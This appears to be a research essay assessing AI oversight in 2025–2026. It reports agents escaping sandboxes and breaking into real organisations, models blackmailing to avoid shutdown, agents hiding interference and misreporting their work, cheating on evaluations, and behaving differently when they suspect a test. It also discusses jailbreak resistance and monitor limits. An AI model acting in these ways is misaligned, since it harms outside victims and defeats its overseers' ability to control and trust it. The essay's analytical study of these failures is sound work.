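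OpenAI also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If that is right, the failure is stronger evidence about how companies test models than about how they protect the public from released ones, though it still affected Hugging Face. In November OpenAI gave four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

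### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

Isolation was again the main safeguard, but this time Claude had no barrier to break. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. When it came across real companies, it mostly took them for part of the exercise.

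The most serious harm came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company behind it, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. It kept going each time, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

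In another run, a newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then reasoned that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026.

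The remaining break-in involved an unreleased research model. It scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped on its own after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the most recent of the three models was the one that stopped. It also warns that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios, which makes them a poor basis for comparing models. The encouraging case is a single run, in which the model stopped only after breaking into a real company.

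The earliest of these break-ins dates from April, about three months before anyone noticed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about them. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, and took a day to identify all three incidents. The evidence had been in its logs since spring, so most of the delay was the time before anybody searched. Public disclosure deserves credit for the discovery, since Anthropic searched only because a competitor had an embarrassing failure, but routine monitoring should have found the break-ins sooner.

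Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure is more informative than most in this record because Anthropic reports both the failures and the number of runs it checked. But the reviewers were looking for one kind of failure, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves in other ways. The rate would also probably be higher if we counted only the runs on machines that somebody had mistakenly connected to the internet.

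Nobody had predicted these particular break-ins, but the mistake behind them was ordinary. Anthropic lists precautions that might have prevented it, such as testing the connections before the runs and watching the logs during them. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give Claude the right aims.

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. There have been similar cases at Google.

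### Medicare and the search through old logs

On 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That figure includes both the time OpenAI took to find the episode in its records and any time it then took to tell the government. Only the first measures detection, but the total matters more to the people who run the portal, since they can't fix a weakness they haven't heard about.

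Other cases surfaced in the same way. In June agents had also entered a New South Wales government website and obtained historical bushfire data that was not public. According to newmoney's *AI agents*, this was the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had sent a warning about. The company attributes the delay to the size of the job, since it is working backwards through 50 petabytes of records, month by month, which costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI says one person would need about 66 million years to read the records if they were plain English text, so it uses AI systems to search them and expects to find more cases.

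The search is better than not looking, and it means much of the record for early 2026 was still incomplete months later. The search also relies on AI systems to recognise misconduct by other AI systems, so even the finished count will be a minimum.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September. The company says it prefers to send a warning whenever its agents' activity suggests a security gap, even if the information they reached may have been public all along, so a warning does not mean that agents broke in. In one group of cases, agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider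 any of those actions breaches. But Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that OpenAI's confirmation of the American cases showed there were dozens of cases in which agents had accessed information without authorisation.

Most of these organisations learned of the activity from OpenAI, long after it happened. These delays are stronger evidence against oversight than the number of organisations is. Hugging Face's defences worked and limited how long the agents could continue their attack, but the 84 days in the Medicare case suggest that outsiders can't always be relied on to do this.

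### Smaller failures that OpenAI chose to publish

On 16 September OpenAI published six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In some cases a model had covered up its mistakes or made up data, and in others it had moved files onto the open internet without permission. Most of these are failures of honesty more than of containment, and a stronger sandbox would not stop an agent from inventing results. To catch that, someone has to check the work, or a monitor has to detect that the agent's report doesn't match what it did.

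A stranger case followed on 18 November. An OpenAI agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person. It never ran them, and it sent no email. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to protect models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If it is right, this is an example of the bad repair that Littlewood and Strigini warned about, in which fixing one fault creates another.

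OpenAI published this case within a few weeks of the incident, compared with nearly three months for the Medicare portal case. The shorter delay may mean that detection is getting faster, or just that an agent inside the company's own systems is easier to monitor than one on a government website. Because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, its reports cannot show how common such behaviour is.

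### What the large counts include

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) explains that the figure covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. It includes failed and successful attempts to get past a safeguard, and incidents from both internal tests and real use. In some tests, the testers were deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The report's sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

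The number of runs matters here, as it did in the invented example of the ten model generations. Asianet Newsable points out that companies may carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, so even a small percentage of bad ones can mean many incidents. Its example is Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to get out of its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. These were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete its task while staying inside the sandbox, so 1.5 per cent is no guide to ordinary use. Anthropic rated all of these cases low in severity, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of the findings. The model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

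The same summary describes a much less reassuring result from a simulation in which testers gave Opus 5.5 what looked like login details for a public software registry. The model took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs. In about a third of cases it suspected it was being tested, which makes the result hard to interpret.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outsiders have found. The state also complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The state's allegations had not been tested in court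 when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* described them.

What counts as losing control is unclear. A United Nations scientific panel described it in September as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July, but it stopped them within about a day of the alert that finally got its attention. The other episodes might have been just as serious, or as minor as an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone. Without a description of each case, the figure of 80 supports the claim that safeguards often fail but provides little evidence about oversight as a whole.

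We also can't add these figures together. California counts the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, but counting agents would give about 700 failures, and counting forbidden messages would give tens of thousands. The attack also accounts for several of the warnings OpenAI sent to other organisations. A graph that mixed such counts would show a steep rise in 2026 even if the behaviour had stayed the same, because companies only began large searches of their logs after July.

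The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in just 10 of the runs, so about 8 per cent of runs included at least one. Counting actions instead of runs would make the problem look almost twice as common. If one unsanctioned action in a run makes another more likely, the 19 actions are also closer to 10 independent pieces of evidence than to 19.

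AISI's 8 per cent cannot be meaningfully compared with the rate in Anthropic's review, though it is nearly 2,000 times as high, because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI counted unsanctioned actions of any sort under its own test conditions. Testers often remove safeguards or set tasks that encourage a model to overstep. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they cause trouble in daily use. On 3 December, OpenAI said that the results of its own adversarial tests depend on the testers' methods, access and resources, and do not show how frequent the problems are in practice, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

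The press figures are nearly useless for estimating how often safeguards fail, and the two counts with denominators are useful only for the narrow questions they were designed to answer. We can learn more from the individual cases because they include dates.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Journalists have mostly called these systems "rogue" agents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, argues that the word misdescribes systems that were pursuing an assigned task with the tools they had been given. If she is right, attention should be on the people who assigned the task and supplied the tools.

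Anthropic's incidents fit her description well. Somebody told Claude to break into a company, gave it the means and wrongly assured it that nothing it could reach was real. Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The attack on Hugging Face also began with an assignment to hack something. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it worked out what it could do.

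But Khlaaf's description leaves out much of what happened in July. OpenAI hadn't given its agents access to the internet or to one another. They gained both by exploiting weaknesses in its systems, some previously unknown. Their written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of scope or wrong and joined in anyway. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group, and a few took part in experiments likely to make them fail their assigned tasks. These agents had strayed far from their instructions, though nothing in the record suggests that they were pursuing any goal beyond better test scores for themselves or their peers.

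The word matters less for deciding whether control failed, because an agent can escape control even when it is only trying to do its assigned task. Its motive does matter for predicting the next failure. If impossible tasks and leaky sandboxes explain most of what happened, engineers know roughly what to fix. If agents readily take on goals from one another, as OpenAI's account suggests some of them did, better sandboxes will help but will not remove the cause. The evidence from July supports both explanations, and Anthropic's incidents mainly support the first, which is easier to fix.

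### The cases compared

In the table, the time to notice runs from the start of the failure until the responsible company recognised it, unless the entry gives a different measure.

| Case | What the safeguard was for | Had anyone predicted it? | Who noticed | How soon | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing agent, 2016 | The score should have rewarded finishing the race | Yes, as a general problem | The researchers | During the experiment | None |
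| Bing's "Sydney", 2023 | Training should have kept the chatbot polite | Microsoft had not expected this kind of use | Users and journalists | Within days | Threatening and manipulative conversations |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tests before release should have caught bad behaviour | Yes in kind, but OpenAI had no test for it | Users, after a few testers had voiced doubts | Within three days | Flattery that could encourage bad decisions |
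| Hugging Face, 2026 | The sandbox should have kept agents offline and apart | Cheating, yes; an organised attack, no | Hugging Face first; OpenAI staff had seen early signs | 9 days after the break-in began; 69 days after the note of 12 May | Stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Isolation should have kept Claude away from real systems | No | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Break-ins at three organisations; 15 systems ran a malicious package |
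| Medicare portal, 2026 | Limits on access should have kept agents out | Not publicly | OpenAI, which was searching its old logs | 84 days until the government knew | Unauthorised access to a statistics portal |
| Email scripts, 2026 | Training should have prevented secret copying of email | No; OpenAI is still unsure of the cause | OpenAI | Made public within a few weeks | None; the agent never ran the scripts |

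## The record of success: what was fixed or caught, and whether the tests can be believed

After some of these failures, people found and corrected the fault. Microsoft shortened the Bing chatbot's conversations, for example, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. Supporters of current methods also cite larger repairs, in which a whole kind of misbehaviour seems to have gone away. Those repairs are the best evidence that supervision works, provided the misbehaviour stopped and didn't just become harder to see.

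### Repairing the models of 2025

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, made the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), writing that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

A year earlier Leike had been much less confident. Companies had started to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Some researchers feared this would produce agents that pick up unintended goals and deceive people to pursue them. The first models trained heavily this way did not ease that fear. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by rigging the checks on its work. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception,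 though Anthropic corrected most of this before release. In invented scenarios, most of these models would also blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries, which he now says "didn't age well".

He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing, in which one model tests another and a third judges the result. Researchers start each audit with a scenario, such as a dark-web shopping assistant. In one recent use of Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, the judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10, so polite replies could not offset a harmful act.

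On Leike's measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released 29 September 2025) was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both 22 May), and Opus 4.5 (24 November) was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

Anthropic measured this itself and had an interest in the result. Its model tied with a competitor's, which makes crude favouritism less likely, but an impartial judge can still miss things. Leike himself calls the method very imperfect, though the best available.

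The clearest fix was for what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful, such as blackmailing the engineer who is about to shut it down. Leike's team added examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning tasks, and synthetic data for the system that decides the rewards. He reports that the rate of this behaviour was "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

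Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which followed in May 2026, reports that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, has scored zero. Anthropic now thinks the tendency came mostly from the text that models first learn from, and that later training failed to remove it. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat without tools. This was enough for a chatbot, but it did not carry over when the model acted as an agent.

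Anthropic tried the obvious fix of training a model on examples of resisting temptations very like those in the test, but the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about why the good choice was good, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A third set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the material. Because these conversations look so different from the test, the improvement is more likely to extend to untested situations.

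This matters for how we read Leike's zero. Sonnet 4.5 reached its near-zero blackmail rate through training on artificial scenarios that resembled the test, and Anthropic says it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. The blackmail rate showed almost no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but the broader audits did show one, which is a good reason to trust them more than any single score.

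### How long a safeguard takes to break

A model might attempt blackmail on its own. Companies also try to stop people from misusing their models, and Britain's AISI, an outside body, has tested how well those efforts work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests.

AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Each method worked across a range of harmful requests, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But getting past the safeguards was becoming harder. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, but more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another model released six months later. AISI credits extra layers of protection, including better safety training and live monitoring,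 and says companies had put more effort into finding and fixing weaknesses quickly.

The figure of 40 comes from a single pair of models, both from 2024 or 2025, so nobody can project it forward as a rate of progress. Some of the difference may also reflect what was public at the time. The first model's weakness was already publicly known, so the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else had spent discovering it. For the second model, the expert had to develop a new method.

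Companies safeguard biology more heavily than almost any other area. AISI usually found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past, and simple, publicly available methods worked on some recent models. Models whose weights are public are especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

More capable models were not reliably safer either. Across the models in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The strength of a safeguard seems to depend mostly on how much work a company puts into it. That is encouraging, since companies can choose to do the work, but it gives no reason to expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable.

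Seven hours is not long for a determined group, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Longer attacks give a company more chances to notice and ban the attacker. These findings suggest that safeguards can be fairly useful for delaying attackers, but can't be relied on to stop every attack.

### Repairs by automated researchers

If repairs depend on effort, AI systems might supply much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. These included deception, flattery, seeking power, reward hacking and claiming more certainty than the model has. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme.

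For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. Agents could build on one another's results.

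The scores rose for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The leading methods also worked for all ten on an extra test the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, the selected methods beat the untrained model almost every time. Results did not carry over when agents practised on only one test, so the variety of tests seems to have been important.

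Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a trial, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good that method is, even if all the methods are equally good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

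Most of the models that the agents repaired were tiny by current standards, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. After the repairs, the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so the program let it pass. But if each result were a coin toss, ten drops in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times. The runs shared some models and questions, so the true odds are less extreme, but the decline is probably real. This matters because people control these systems largely by giving them instructions.

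A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, and the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

The automated researchers misbehaved too. A monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 proposed methods for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. Mostly the agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Eight tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of this affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

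All of this required a test that could detect the fault. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to work towards when nobody has a measure of the problem, as with a kind of failure that first appears in a new model. They also did not check whether the repairs would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning. For misbehaviour that people already know how to measure, the study is good evidence that repairs are coming to require little effort. Most of the work is then in discovering what to measure.

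### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had deceived people more than its predecessor did, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and, without asking, it went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

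The testing succeeded in this case. OpenAI had no measure of flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it measured the relevant behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, gave up a planned product because of the result, and never released the model to the public.

The training itself failed. The new model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but still respects boundaries. Training a model not to give up may unintentionally teach it to keep going when it is told no.

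OpenAI intends to look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour, build later versions on the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The experience with blackmail suggests testing this fix in situations quite unlike the ones OpenAI trains on.

A check before release also comes too late for some dangers. The agents' attack on Hugging Face and Claude's break-ins all happened during tests. Refusing to release a model protects its future users, but not outsiders whom the model can reach while the company is still building it. OpenAI also made this decision two months after a humiliating public failure, and we don't know whether it would do the same in a quieter year with a competitor about to launch.

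### When a model recognises the test

All the results so far, good and bad, depend on models behaving in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. Evaluation awareness threatens that assumption, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic had this problem with the tests on which Claude's blackmail rate reached zero. Haiku 4.5 was the first model with a perfect score. According to its safety report, which Willison quotes, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from an expanded set of blackmail and similar scenarios because the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 had done. The scenarios were many variations on three basic stories, so Anthropic expected that the model usually recognised them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.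 The zero blackmail rates from autumn 2025 are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

Awareness of being tested varies greatly between models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran a simulation in which managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. In 12 of 20 runs (60 per cent), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 25 per cent of runs, and the models from other companies did so in between 0 and 10 per cent. These are minimum rates, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

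Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved worst in that simulation, even though it was the most suspicious of being tested. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. It was about as likely to hide the interference when it mentioned a test (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8). So few runs show little about cause, but suspicion need not improve behaviour. A model might reason that nothing in a test is real, so it can do as it likes.

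During Anthropic's tests in 2026, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet after deciding that the internet it could see was fake. So a model's habit of suspecting that it is being tested can make its test results unreliable and also make it more dangerous outside tests.

Anthropic looked inside its models to find out how much their awareness of being tested was improving their scores. White-box methods examine the numbers a model computes as it works, which can show signs that it suspects a test even when it doesn't say so. Leike reports that while developing Opus 4.5, his team found and removed a set of training data that was causing a lot of evaluation awareness. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, the model should then have behaved worse in the tests. The final model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness affects the scores,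 but much less than real progress does. He adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

This is a good kind of evidence because it tests a prediction that could have failed. But it is one company's account of one model, and Anthropic changed other things about the model during the same months, which could have outweighed any bad behaviour that came to light. White-box methods also have limits. AISI instructed models to do badly in tests on purpose, then tried to detect this by looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. This worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task.

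### Good behaviour and the appearance of it

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that when a model stops misbehaving in tests, its developers may not be able to tell why. He calls one difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. Years later, investigators found that Armstrong had been doping throughout and had run a very sophisticated operation to hide it.

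Karnofsky gives three possible explanations for why developers might catch a model deceiving people less often after training it against deception. The model may have become more honest, it may have become better at deceiving, or it may have learned to judge when it would get caught and to deceive people only when it wouldn't. He thinks the third could be useful, because developers could audit often enough that a model would usually expect to be caught. But it would leave them exposed to what he calls the King Lear problem.

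Karnofsky worries that an AI system might behave well, perhaps even sincerely, while people are in charge, and behave differently once it could take over, much as two of King Lear's daughters flatter him until he gives them his kingdom and then despise him. Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only in the laboratory, and Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company partly by testing the cars on ordinary roads. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system, because it would mean giving the system a real chance to seize power.

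The Armstrong problem can arise without a scheming model, because developers who repair whatever their audits detect will tend to leave behind whatever their audits miss. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which audits can detect 80, and its developers remove 72 of those. The auditors now find 8 faults instead of 80, a fall of 90 per cent, but the true total has fallen by only 72 per cent, from 100 to 28. The audits overstate a real improvement, and they can't detect 20 of the 28 remaining faults. If audits could detect only 20 of the original 100 faults, and the developers removed 18 of them, the auditors would still report a fall of 90 per cent, although the true fall would be 18 per cent.

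Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure and found some that the older audits had missed. In simulations, agents quietly altered work they objected to, helped a user cover up fraud, deliberately mislabelled data and coached people to leak confidential information. In the simulated experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score on the old blackmail test, overrode its managers in 13 of 20 runs, though it told them so each time. Ten of the twelve models never interfered secretly, but for any one of them, 20 runs without secret interference are compatible with a rate as high as 14 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted their scenarios until something went wrong, so their rates do not show how often these failures would happen in ordinary work.

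Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful about what tests can show. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he argued that models have so far become better aligned as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He was especially encouraged that researchers had seen no very significant scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own long-term goals, or collusion between models. A model that merely misunderstands its instructions can still usefully check another model's work, but two scheming models might cover for each other.

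Critics replied that Barak was confusing detected misalignment with actual misalignment. They said companies will keep training a model until it looks good, so it will look good whether or not it is aligned. Barak granted that monitoring can miss things and that evaluation awareness is a concern. But he answered that the methods are "not completely useless", so the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited. He also pointed to the experience of people who use the models every day, which matches the test results.

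Barak is surely right about common faults. Millions of people use these models for purposes that no tester thought of, and somebody would notice if the models lied constantly. But he gives no figure for the gap, and we can learn much less from daily use about faults that are rare, well hidden or confined to unusual circumstances. We can learn almost nothing about how a model would act with a real chance to take power, because no user has given one that chance. His argument is fairly strong against Armstrong but weak against Lear.

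### Leike's assessment after the summer of 2026

Leike made his assessment about five months before OpenAI's agents started breaking into other organisations' systems. The break-ins don't change the results he reported for 2025, when audit scores improved and simple training removed blackmail from the tests. He hadn't called the problem solved, and he warned that developers were still working "on easy mode", with models whose output people can read and understand.

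Leike also claimed to have solid evidence that companies can keep misbehaviour under control while they expand reinforcement learning. The summer's events are evidence against that claim, at least for OpenAI. In the company's training logs, forbidden behaviour by its agents had become more common as training continued. Leike had feared this trend early in 2025 but thought his field had learned to reverse it.

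The evidence from Anthropic is more mixed. The break-ins began with a human mistake, but Opus 4.7 continued even after identifying its target as a real company. By Anthropic's account, that model had a perfect score on the blackmail test, which measures whether an agent will act against the people it works for. The break-ins came from agents that pursued their assigned work too aggressively. In 2025, safety training that covered chatbots had left a gap when the models became agents, and the tests left a similar gap in 2026. Barak had identified part of it in March, when he wrote that alignment research needed to look beyond single conversations to systems of vast numbers of agents.

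Some researchers had drawn bolder conclusions than Leike from the same good results. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. By Bayes's rule, that change requires evidence about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if it does not. Good scores on tests that the models often recognised are hardly that strong, since a dangerous model might have produced them too. Dalrymple may have had other reasons, but anyone who lowered their estimate that much because of the audits should have partly raised it again by September.

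OpenAI did become more cautious. In a statement quoted by Engadget, it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. If Leike is right that simple repairs work once developers know about a fault, later models should overstep their limits less often, including in situations nobody trained them for. GPT-6.1 Astra, an early test of this at OpenAI, overstepped more often than its predecessor. But OpenAI may have done much of Astra's training before it understood the July attack, so the company's next models will be a fairer test.

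## Whether several safeguards fail together

Every kind of safeguard in the record has failed at some time, but developers seldom rely on just one. With defence in depth, harm happens only if every layer fails on the same occasion. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes normally have to line up before an accident happens. A pessimist who predicts that oversight will fail because each safeguard has failed must therefore show that the safeguards will fail together.

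### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose three safeguards each fail on 1 per cent of dangerous occasions. If the failures are independent, so that one safeguard's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause that disables all three. Each layer still fails 1 per cent of the time, 0.1 per cent from the shared cause and 0.9 per cent on its own. The chance that all three fail is now about

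0.001 + 0.009<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Joint failure has become a thousand times as likely, although no single layer has got worse, and anyone who tested the layers one at a time would see no difference. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the total. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause would roughly halve it.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that are caused by events that disable the whole group, so it is 0.1 in this example. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and says it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

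Engineers often estimate beta by structured judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method for nuclear plant control systems in which assessors grade a design on eight factors and add up the scores. The worst grade on every factor gives a beta of 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. If three layers each fail 1 per cent of the time, even a beta of 0.001 implies a joint failure rate about eleven times as high as if they failed independently.

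Engineers rely on judgement here because they usually have plenty of data on how often single components fail and very little on common causes, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out. The beta-factor model is also crude, since it assumes a shared cause disables every component. The more detailed alpha-factor model uses the fractions of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, but needs even more of the scarce data.

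### Why separate checks miss the same things

Layers can fail together even when they have no part in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. Half the faults are easy, and both checkers catch all of those. The other half are hard, and each checker misses 20 per cent of them. Both then miss 4 per cent of the hard faults, which is 2 per cent of all faults and twice what independence predicts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which builds on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee:

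chance that both fail = (average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two failure rates rise and fall together from case to case. In this example it adds 1 percentage point.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

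Redundancy still helped, even though the programs' failures were correlated. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a majority vote would have averaged less than one failure, so multiplying their failure rates would have exaggerated the benefit several hundred times.

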